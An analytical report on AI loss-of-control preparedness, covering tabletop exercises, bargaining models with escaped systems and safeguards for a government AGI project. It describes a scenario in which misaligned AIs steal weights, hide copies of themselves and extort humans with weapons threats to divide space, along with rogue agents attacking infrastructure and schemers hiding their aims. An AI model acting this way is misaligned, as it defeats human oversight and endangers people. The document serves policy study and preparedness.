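On 4 December, Iran attacks an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates with drones. Russia and China warn that they may use nuclear weapons if American AI keeps advancing. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. This averts a world war, which would have given Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, now called Deep-2, their best chance of taking over.

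### The settlement

The two systems had put that chance at only 10%, and they expect it to fall as Elara-3 improves. They contact Elara-3 without any person watching, threaten to use the conventional and biological weapons they have gathered, and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. The three systems agree that Deep-2 will get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports all of this to the White House, which accepts because it sees no alternative.

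The public part of the agreement is an arms-control treaty that stops AI development. For the first few months, countries switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and inspectors watch the rest. The three systems also design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the treaty. Only the most senior American officials know that Consensus-1 will also enforce the division of space. People survive and become rich, but they permanently lose three quarters of space. China's leaders, who had trusted Deep-2, later lose power to a world government led by the United States.

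Kokotajlo found the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, but took it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's exercises. He could also imagine the United States refusing to negotiate and winning the race, or a third world war.

One reader thought the scenario far too generous to officials and the public. The reader argued that four hospital deaths would be in the news for a day, and that it might take about 10,000 deaths to change policy. The events of 2026 give this some support. President Trump still considered fears about AI overblown after that summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents, though nobody died in them.

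The American government makes mostly sensible decisions and still loses most of what it was trying to protect. OpenBrain had let the system guard its own weights, so the shutdown order came after the theft. Officials later have to rely on Elara-3 for their account of a negotiation they did not attend. Tests in October could not rule out that Elara-3 was also misaligned. Later tests look better, and Elara-3 is trustworthy in the story, but a real White House would have had to guess whether it was.

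### A shutdown that came too late

One player has described a tabletop exercise in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, in which participants played officials facing an invented crisis. The players included well-known AI thinkers and former senior officials. In the game, an AI went rogue so openly that nobody could miss the warning. The players shut down AI internationally and unplugged the servers, but this took a few months. By then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers, and the players concluded that they had lost.

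The argument from this result is that an international shutdown takes time, during which a system can hide a copy of itself, and one hidden copy of a superintelligent system is enough for it to eventually win. The player thinks that some copy of such a system is practically certain to go rogue, since individual agents already misbehave and people can unplug them only because they are too weak to prevent it.

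The first two steps are plausible. Even the AISI test in July, on the institute's own machines, ran for days before anyone noticed a problem. A search for hidden copies has to find every one. If a system has hidden 20 copies and investigators have a 95% chance of finding each, independently of the others, the chance of finding all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In practice the searches would not be independent, because a clue from one copy might lead to the others, or all the copies might use a hiding place that nobody thinks to search.

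The third step is much weaker. The players did not play out the system's victory, but largely agreed at the end that it would probably find a way to rebuild its power, by manipulating people, hacking or some method they had not thought of. The last possibility is hard to argue against but also hard to test.

A few computers may also be a poor base for taking over the world. Agent-4 avoids being limited to a few computers for as long as it can, and it becomes dangerous after its escape because governments run it in their data centres. In the Washington game, the players had unplugged the data centres that a hidden system would need. The treaty in the 2026 scenario allows some secret computing power, provided intelligence agencies can keep it below 5% of the world's total. Whether 5%, or even a few machines, is safe depends on how much hardware a superintelligent system needs, and neither the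 game nor the scenario can show how much that is.

A system could still wait until people turned their data centres back on. The shutdown would have given people more time, which helps only if they use it to find the copies or build defences. The players had acted as if they had all the time they needed to build safer systems.

They had also switched off every AI that might have helped to find the escaped one. Some people therefore want to keep trusted systems running. Christiano has discussed the idea that aligned AIs could copy any strategy a rogue AI uses, so the side with more resources would usually win. The player doubts this because it seems to require handing the fight to AIs that people can trust completely, and perhaps building ever stronger ones in case another rogue AI is hiding.

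The 2026 scenario gives reasons for both views. An aligned system can expect human help and does not have to keep a false story consistent. A misaligned one can attack wherever attack is easier than defence, without asking permission. If a government wants trusted systems for the search, it has to choose them before the emergency. In the scenario, the United States can keep Elara-3 running when it shuts down Agent-4 because a different company had built Elara-3 separately.

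### What each side could offer

If people cannot find every copy, they might bargain with the system. They could offer it computing power, a promise not to delete it, or a share of future resources. In return, the system could stop its attacks, reveal where its copies are, and explain how it got out.

Making a deal with an AI system doesn't require the system to have feelings. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at the AI safety group Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that AIs only need to "act like they're able to make deals".

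A simple model gives the lowest price a system would accept. Let *t* be its chance of taking over if it refuses, *s* the share of future resources that people offer, and *k* the chance that people keep their promise. Suppose that it gets nothing if its takeover fails or people cheat, and that it values resources in proportion to their amount. It should accept if *ks* is greater than *t*, or

*s* > *t*/*k*

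With the scenario's 10% chance of takeover, the price depends heavily on trust:

| Chance that people keep the promise (*k*) | Share the system must get (*s*) |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 10% |
| 50% | More than 20% |
| 20% | More than 50% |
| 10% | No share is enough |

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* also argues, without the formula, that people would have to offer a powerful AI better terms to make up for the risk that they will break their promises. A schemer is an AI that hides its real aims while working against its developers. Buck (2025), who co-wrote the post, doubts in *Linkpost* that an AI strong enough to take over would accept such a deal. A weaker one might, because it may have no other good options.

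By this measure, Agent-4 and Deep-2 do very well. They get 75% of space in exchange for a 10% chance of taking everything, so they would gain even if the agreement had only a 14% chance of holding. The Americans accept because they are more afraid of losing, and because a war would kill many people even if they won it. Giving up distant galaxies may matter little to someone who cares mainly about life on Earth. But the Americans gave up far more than the other side needed, at a time when their own position was improving.

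A government could offer much less to an AI whose wants are limited. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* argues that some AIs may get little benefit from additional resources once they have a modest amount, so it would take very little to buy them off. A government would probably not know whether an escaped system was one of these, and a clever system would have reason to pretend that it was not.

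### Why promises would be hard to verify

A commitment is credible when others believe its maker will keep it, and an AI has good reasons to doubt human promises. Developers decide what it sees and routinely lie to it in tests, so an offer could be another test, as Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* likewise describes AIs as very vulnerable when they try to judge what is true. An honesty policy, which states when a company will tell its AIs the truth, could help if the AIs believe the company will follow it.

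An escaped system has less of this problem because it can read the news and check some claims for itself. But once it has revealed its copies, people can delete them, and have less reason to pay.

People would find it even harder to check the system's side of the bargain. Even if it handed over ten copies of itself, it could not easily prove that there were no others. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superhuman AI, also argues that training is unlikely to give an AI the human sense of honour. Not even all people keep promises to strangers. This is a strong argument against trusting an AI's character, but a system with no sense of honour might still keep a bargain as long as breaking it would leave the system worse off.

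To be useful, a promise has to be conditional. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, each of two parties does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. An unconditional promise to cooperate invites the other side to cheat. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a promise to cooperate only if the other side does can solve the problem, but it is much harder to make binding because it requires a more complicated pattern of behaviour. A government would have to convince the system that payment would follow full disclosure, and only full disclosure, perhaps years later and under a different president.

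AIs may be better than people at checking each other's promises. *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which one AI hides in its code a promise to share the gains of a takeover, and another AI checks the code. People cannot yet read a promise in a model's weights, and it is unclear whether AIs will be able to. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-1 can rely on each other at first because neither can seize power alone. For the final settlement, they rely on Consensus-1, which they helped to design. World leaders also trust Consensus-1, though they cannot check it, and many of them are wrong to do so.

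Shorter deals would need less trust. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, instead of ones that depend on long-term promises. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo describes a different arrangement in which an AI works safely for a fixed term and people pay it later if they can confirm that it complied. This would suit an AI still on its developer's computers, where people can inspect its work. With an escaped system, a government might trade one small concession at a time for one piece of information, such as a security flaw that engineers can confirm within hours. These trades would not settle whether the system has hidden copies, but they would give each side some evidence about how the other behaves.

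Making AIs better at keeping commitments could also make their threats more effective, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that this ability enables extortion and brinkmanship. The leaders in *Colossus* restore the link because they believe the computers will carry out their threats. A government that paid an escaped system would give other systems a reason to escape, unless the escaped one got much less than it could have earned by staying.

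### Stories as evidence

Writing a story forces its author to decide what happens next, which can reveal a problem that a list of risks would miss. In the 2026 scenario, the weights are stolen before the shutdown order, so the order has much less effect than officials expect. Kokotajlo, who had spent years on such forecasts, said that before reading the scenario he had not carefully considered how two misaligned AIs might cooperate after one was stolen.

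Stories are poor evidence of how likely these events are. The scenario's main author found it plausible that the treaty would hold or that it would collapse into war, and could not say which was more likely. He or she chose to have the treaty hold partly because that was easier to model. Adding detail can also make a story more convincing while making it less likely. If ten events must happen in order, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance.

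Agreement between stories adds little evidence if their writers share assumptions. One later scenario ended so much like *AI 2027*'s slowdown that its author was surprised, and wondered whether the similarity reflected something real or a lack of imagination. The author had taken the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. Similarly, if players in exercises based on *AI 2027* often end up with a grand treaty or a hidden superintelligence, the cause may be the rules and the people who take part.

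A story can still show something a government would need in many versions of events. The treaty works only because engineers had already developed ways to check what data centres were doing, and the author ended up thinking this work was more important than they had before. Officials can find out whether they have such tools without first agreeing on how likely an escape is.

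## RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise: a cyberattack with no known author

Over about two months beginning in spring 2025, RAND ran a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency four times. In each run, a group of American officials and policy analysts advised a fictional president on a deadly cyberattack that nobody could trace. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025) that the players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed for the attack.

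The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a security crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. The players represented the interests of their assigned departments but did not have to imitate the people who ran them. RAND had written the events in advance, but the players could choose what to recommend. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation.

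### The two turns

The exercise is set in late 2025 or early 2026. In turn 1, an attack hits software-controlled machines, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. The players must consider who is responsible, whether to use force against any suspected country, and whether to shut down digital systems.

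In Turn 2, set a week later, the committee learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are now spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take control of factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. Smith and colleagues do not name a developer, and nobody in the scenario has authority over the agents. This is a loss of control in the strict sense, since many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so far.

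### Who played

RAND looked first for current and former officials whose offices had dealt with AI policy, then widened the search to other agencies with national security duties. It invited people from the departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. The analysts came from RAND, universities and other think tanks.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
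|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Two thirds of the players were analysts. The fourth group was the only one in which everyone had government experience, while the third had one such person and nine junior analysts.

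### Why the response depended on the attacker

In turn 1, every group discussed whether China was behind the attack. The players' preferred response and the role they wanted China to play both depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
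| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent from spreading | Close partner |

The players thought the United States could not do all of this at once. It would be very hard to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking the Chinese government to help contain an agent on both countries' networks.

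A simple model, which is not part of RAND's exercise, shows how sure a government would need to be. Let *p* be the chance that China launched the attack, *A* the harm from cooperating with China if it did, and *B* the harm from confronting China if it did not. Confrontation is the better choice when *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or

*p* > *B*/(*A* + *B*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the government should be more than 50% sure that China was responsible before confronting it. If wrongly confronting China is nine times as bad, the government should be more than 90% sure. There is a good case for a high threshold, because a mistaken confrontation could start a war between nuclear powers and would also deprive the United States of an ally against the agents. But the opposite mistake could also be serious, because American officials might share details of their network defences with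 the government that had just attacked them.

The model leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence, which the players were reluctant to take because they feared more attacks. Smith and colleagues report that uncertainty about what was coming next would push the players towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. The pressure on a committee to act could therefore be greatest when it knows very little about whom to act against.

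To attribute the attack, the players wanted a reliable way to find out where an agent came from or who owned it, and a separate way to judge whether the attack was deliberate. Finding that the agents ran on a Chinese model would not prove that China had attacked, because anyone can download the weights of many Chinese models. Even if the agents had come from a Chinese laboratory, the laboratory might have lost control of them by accident. China would then be both the source of the attack and the partner the United States most needed, because the laboratory would know the system best.

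In RAND's exercise, the government learns the source of the attack within a week. Tracing the Hugging Face intrusion took nine days. The American government would have more resources after an attack that killed 26 people, but it would also be tracing attacks on many systems at once.

### A channel to Beijing

Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI, and they wanted it in place before a crisis. The two governments had already tried to discuss the subject at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, but the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as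 a trap. The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

Discussions about an emergency channel resumed in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. A September proposal covered much of what RAND's players had asked for. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, each country would warn the other about rogue AI anywhere in the world, and would disclose when one of its own autonomous systems had done something that looked like an attack. After President Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, both governments announced that they would create a channel for AI incidents. The American statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses the president's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

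Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China were establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Without such reporting, a hotline may be of little use in the first days. A reporting rule would not help if a company had not noticed what its own agents were doing, as happened at OpenAI in July.

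A hotline would also not settle who was responsible, because a government would deny launching an attack whether or not it had. A denial would be more convincing if it came with server logs or a captured copy of the agent, but sharing these could reveal how a country monitors its own networks. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

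### Actions the players would take whatever the cause

Because the best responses to different attackers conflicted, the players looked for "no-regret" actions, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They identified three:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker may have compromised
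- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

This is the most practical part of the exercise, because a government can start on it without knowing who it is fighting. None of the three would commit the United States to confronting or trusting China.

But even "no-regret" measures can cause harm. A data centre may run a hospital's records or a bank's payments as well as the agents, and isolating it would cut off all of them. The players expected emergency measures in general to have significant effects on the economy and society, but could not estimate these effects and asked for an analysis of them for each measure. Better defences take time to build, so much of their value would come from work done before the attack.

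### What the players could not do

In every run, the players wanted to shut down machines that the attacker might have infected. They doubted that the government could do this on a large scale, and they did not know which machines were most at risk. To shut down machines selectively, officials would need to know what robots, vehicles and control systems were in use and reach the companies that made or ran them. Many of the robots might be imports, in which case officials would have to ask foreign companies as well.

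Some players suggested physical shutdown switches, since an attacker could disable one that relied on software. Two groups, considering what the government might have done earlier, raised concerns about security and civil rights. If officials can stop every delivery robot in a city, an attacker who gains the same access can too.

The players also had no list of what to disconnect first. They relied instead on the Department of Homeland Security's categories of critical infrastructure, which were too broad for working out which facilities were most exposed or how to take them offline. They wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, in case the originals could not be recovered. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government might not be able to coordinate any of this over ordinary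 networks.

The players wanted to capture copies of the agents and study them quickly, but noted that most people with the right skills work for private companies. Some suggested building a team within the government to do this, and others proposed an emergency partnership with AI laboratories. A partnership could probably start sooner, but one of the laboratories might turn out to have built the agents. Officials would also need information from the owners of the affected networks to see what the agents were doing.

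Players discussed public reaction in two of the four runs. In turn 1, they worried that panic would interfere with the response. In turn 2, they disagreed about what to ask of civilians. Some thought people could help with civil defence, perhaps even by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Both groups wanted a plan for communicating with the public.

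All four groups wanted to counterattack in turn 2 but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area and could destroy the systems people were trying to save. At least some players in every run also wanted to keep developing AI during the crisis, because they expected to need it for defence. A government that shut down data centres indiscriminately would lose that option.

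RAND had given the agents no known motives and no way of answering, so discussion alone could not have shown the players what the agents were trying to do. The players said they needed to understand a rogue agent's motivations and psychology before they could communicate with it. Officials can isolate an infected data centre without knowing why the agent is there, but they would need to know more about its aims to predict its next target or decide whether it might accept a deal.

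Above all, the players wanted a detailed response plan. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) set out RAND's advice on preparing one in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

### An exercise with ambiguous intelligence

On 8 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a crisis simulation in which the players were unsure whether an AI system was out of control at all. It took place in Washington, alongside a technology symposium at Johns Hopkins University. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how the players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a laboratory developing advanced AI. Later reports in the simulation added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence.

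RAND's players start out knowing that an attack has caused harm but not who is responsible, whereas the institute's players suspect an AI system before any harm has been confirmed. A government in the institute's scenario could still stop the system early if the laboratory cooperated, but it would have to justify a costly intervention with weak evidence. The institute also had participants play China and American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department. RAND's players had to guess how China would respond because nobody played it.

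Less is known about what happened in the institute's exercise. The institute reported that the teams struggled to verify intelligence, contain the system and decide on a proportionate response, but it did not report what they decided. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered every possibility. RAND's players reached a similar view about the lack of a plan. The two events took place within months of each other and probably drew on similar circles of policy experts, so their agreement is weaker evidence that governments lack a plan than two unrelated findings would be.

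*AI Loss of Control Risk*, published later by the Institute for Security and Technology, recommends handling ambiguous signs through "indications and warning", a method from intelligence work in which analysts decide in advance which signs to watch for. If officials have already agreed on what would count as serious evidence, they have less to argue about when it arrives.

### What four runs can show

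Smith and colleagues present their findings as an initial view, and four runs are too few to support much more. If only half of all such groups would raise a particular point, the chance that four independent groups would all raise it is about 6%, so even a point that came up in every run may be much less than universal. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs.

A large share of the participants were analysts, and RAND does not separate the findings by group, so the published account does not show whether the officials in the fourth run reacted differently from the junior analysts in the third. The officials may also have been unusual, since RAND invited many of them because they worked on AI or had shown an interest in it. A real Principals Committee might take longer to consider the possibility that no human was directing the attack.

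The more serious limitation is that the exercise is scripted. In turn 2, RAND tells the players that rogue agents are responsible, and the players can rely on this because it comes from the people running the game. The exercise therefore cannot show whether a government would work this out for itself, or what it would do if its intelligence agencies disagreed. The agents also spread regardless of what the players recommend in turn 1, so the players' conclusion that an effective response might be nearly impossible was partly a reaction to how far RAND had decided the agents would spread.

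Some exercises respond more to their players than RAND's did. In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise with members of two congressional committees in which an AI agent played Beijing during a crisis over Taiwan. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, when the American side protected the main transport hubs, the agent targeted the logistics software they relied on. This tested the players' choices in a way that a fixed script cannot. But unlike the players in RAND's exercise, they knew who their opponent was, and the agent could imitate Beijing only as well as its training allowed.

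RAND's format has the advantage of being short enough to repeat with many groups. Girven, writing for RAND, counts 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year, in which participants played for more than 1,400 hours in total. Robot Insurgency accounts for four of those runs and about 100 of the hours. RAND later used the format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, as Shamir, van Soest and colleagues describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026).

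Players in other scenarios also struggled to establish the facts. In one, China announces a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within a year, and an American company claims to have already built it. Girven reports that the players in six runs wanted a credible way to check such technical claims.

Girven says the exercise aims at preparedness rather than prediction, and it is more useful for that. It can show that experienced officials do not know of a list of systems to unplug. Someone in the government can then check whether one exists. If it does, the people who would need it should know about it; if not, one will be easier to write before an attack.

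Smith and colleagues suggested giving future players some of the missing abilities, such as rapid attribution, to see which would help. A fair test would compare similar groups playing the same scenario with and without each ability. Some players could also receive a confident but wrong attribution, which never happens in the original exercise.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

A larger record comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort among technologies, and it can keep its choices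 secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

The teams were racing to build AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When one team came close, a team that was behind often attacked to stop it. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events, and many victims learned of it only late in the game. Governments usually reacted to problems after they appeared.

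The results are discouraging for RAND's players, who wanted rapid cooperation with China against a rogue agent. When the two governments negotiated near the end of a game, they usually failed to agree on terms. In the few games where they agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, at least one side often cheated. The comparison is imperfect, because the teams in these games were competing for an enormous prize, while an agent that threatened both countries would give them a stronger common interest. The results still suggest that a government should not count on negotiating the terms of cooperation during the crisis.

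No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Many of the players knew about the dangers, and some worked on them professionally. If one team in ten would have delayed, the chance of seeing no delay in 40 independent games would be about 1.5%, so the pattern is probably not a coincidence. But it may reflect the game more than how real companies would behave, because a player who gambles on the final turn risks only losing a game. Some teams agreed to pause at an earlier stage, and those games often ended better.

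Playing the game 43 times does not remove the influence of its design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the governments' slowness is partly a result of the rules. Three of the four researchers wrote the game, ran it and interpreted the results, and the team had written records for only 17 of the games. Most players came from Europe and North America, and many already worked in AI or were training to. Players generally portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, but they were more comfortable playing Western roles, so their portrayal is weak evidence of how Beijing would behave.

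Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say the game is mainly for teaching. The game also ends before players reach the problem that RAND's players faced. When a team deploys its most advanced AI, a dice roll usually decides whether the system is safe. If it is not, the facilitator describes a bad ending, and the players never have to respond.

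## When the state paid for the system

In Robot Insurgency, nobody knows who built the dangerous agents. In RAND's later exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, the developer is well known, and the government has publicly backed and funded it. Shamir and colleagues describe a fictional frontier model, FlowGPT, that criminals are using for large-scale cyberattacks. The cabinet has to decide whether to act against a national champion.

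RAND's European branch designed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the cabinet. FlowGPT does what its users ask, so the scenario involves misuse rather than loss of control. The cabinet still has to judge how serious the threat is and decide whether to restrict the system, while the developer has most of the information.

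### Two turns and what the players discussed

In turn 1 the government has some leverage because it can pressure the developer it funds. The players proposed ways to protect vulnerable systems, ranging from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on critical infrastructure. But they spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or still a routine problem, and afterwards they wanted governments to agree in advance on when attacks become a crisis. Nobody had assessed how exposed infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so the players could not tell what to protect first.

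In turn 2, a competing model appears with the same abilities and few safety constraints, and anyone can download its weights. This removes the leverage, because the criminals can switch to the other model if the cabinet restricts FlowGPT, and no government can recall the downloaded copies.

Real open-weight models were less capable than this in 2026, though they were improving quickly. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports an official test in which models attacked a simulated network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks as of June. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents, so restricting open-weight models would also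 take tools away from defenders.

The players also had to choose whether to share intelligence about the attacks with a few trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with potential adversaries. They wanted international arrangements that governments could activate quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow. They found specific public advice for the organisations most at risk more useful than broad warnings or silence.

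### The conflict of interest

To act against FlowGPT's developer, the cabinet would have to admit a failure of governance and accept the political and economic damage of acting against a strategic asset. It also had no reliable way to evaluate the model and depended on the developer's voluntary risk assessments. The developer had a reason to report that the risk was low, which the government also had a reason to believe.

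Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model is too dangerous to leave online. They can ask an independent evaluator or the developer to assess it, but the developer is much more likely to call a dangerous model acceptable.

| | Independent evaluator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of calling a safe model acceptable | 90% | 98% |
| Chance of calling a dangerous model acceptable | 20% | 80% |
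| Chance that the model is dangerous if the report says "acceptable" | 5% | 17% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous if the report says "dangerous" | 67% | 71% |

The developer's reassurance should lower the officials' estimate of the risk only from 20% to 17%. A cabinet that trusted it as much as an independent report would underestimate the risk by a factor of three. Officials should take a warning from the developer very seriously, because the developer has strong reasons not to give one.

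The players thought that funding and procurement would give a government leverage to demand more information. A state that pays for a model can make access for its inspectors a condition of the grant, which is harder to do with a company it doesn't fund. The condition has to be in the contract before the crisis, though, and a threat to withdraw the money is not very convincing if carrying it out would embarrass the government.

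The players wanted independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks. Grimm argues in *Getting frontier access* that Germany should build an institute modeled on Britain's AISI, which can pay more than the government usually does and hire from abroad. Such an institute would also need some distance from the ministry that funds the national developer. The United States had a similar conflict of interest in nuclear power, where the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress split the commission in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

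European governments have good reasons to support a developer of their own despite this conflict. In June 2026, the American government abruptly cut off access to frontier models after researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, access to Mythos 5 returned on 30 June, but only for approved American government bodies and participants in a cyber-defence programme. Fable 5 returned the next day. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that allied defenders need their own control over the same abilities that lead states to restrict a model. A government that funds a national developer to avoid depending on Washington may end up in the FlowGPT cabinet's position.

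### Safeguards for a government-run project

Some proposals go much further than funding a developer. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The government would then be the developer, and officials would deal with the system directly rather than through a separate company.

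*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven safeguards to reduce the danger if the United States pursues such a project, based partly on interviews with experts. It takes no position on whether the United States should pursue one.

The first is early warning. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. The threshold for reporting would be well below the threshold for stopping, to give people time to act. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who thought a decision was unsafe could take it to a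 panel outside their chain of command, through a representative so that they could stay anonymous.

The second safeguard makes stopping easier. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as any Toyota worker can stop the production line. A designated colleague would carry out the order. That person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever ordered the halt would then have to justify it, perhaps within an hour, and more senior people would have to approve a longer halt. The president could also order a halt, but because the data centres would have no connection to outside networks, the order would have to go through the same designated colleague. The isolation protects the shutdown from hackers, but it also means that the project must always be able to reach that person.

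Development would also stop at fixed checkpoints: before and after the main training run, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before it gained access to more systems or data. At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk was acceptably low. Nuclear regulators already ask for something similar when they require reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Requiring a safety case would put the burden of proof on the technical team, whereas in *AI 2027* it falls on the worried researchers.

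The third safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts, which would judge the safety cases and need a supermajority to let the project continue. Congress would give the board binding authority over whether to train a new frontier model or use one inside the project, but not over how to use AI in foreign policy. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the appointment rules from the board that oversees America's nuclear weapons facilities, whose members need Senate approval and can't all come from one party. Unlike the Department of Energy, which may reject that board's recommendations, the AGI project would have to obey its board's decisions.

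The remaining four safeguards are meant to keep the people in charge well informed and able to change course:

- Auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would look for weaknesses in the safety methods. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint and have no part in managing the risk, since people who manage a risk may be inclined to underestimate it.
- An intelligence and planning division would track rival countries. It would be separate from the teams building AGI, so that they could not exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. It would also prepare for an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese breakthrough, the theft of model weights and an attempted coup by insiders.
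- A national laboratory would develop ways to check whether countries were keeping to an agreement on AI, including controls built into computer chips. This would make it easier to stop without having to trust a rival.
- The board would limit how much AI could speed up the project's own research. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

Several of these measures address failures in the real cases. If OpenAI staff had had a duty to report, the people handling the July incident might have known about the message board that colleagues had found in May. The right to halt a run would have been less useful, because the tests were largely unattended.

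Most of the safeguards also work only while the model is on the project's computers. To deal with theft of the weights, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes only better security beforehand and crisis diplomacy afterwards.

The strictest safeguard could halt the whole project. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and accepts that following the rules would delay AGI until somebody can. A government that had started the project to beat China might not accept that delay. If the board refused permission, Congress could change the law that gave the board its power.

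### Arguments for a single project

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes its most urgent argument about security. Drawing on interviews with more than 100 specialists, it concludes that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. China may therefore sometimes know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does, since American agencies do not spy on American companies. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed insiders, and some of the text is redacted, so outsiders can't easily check how bad the problem is. Some cases are public, including that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets.

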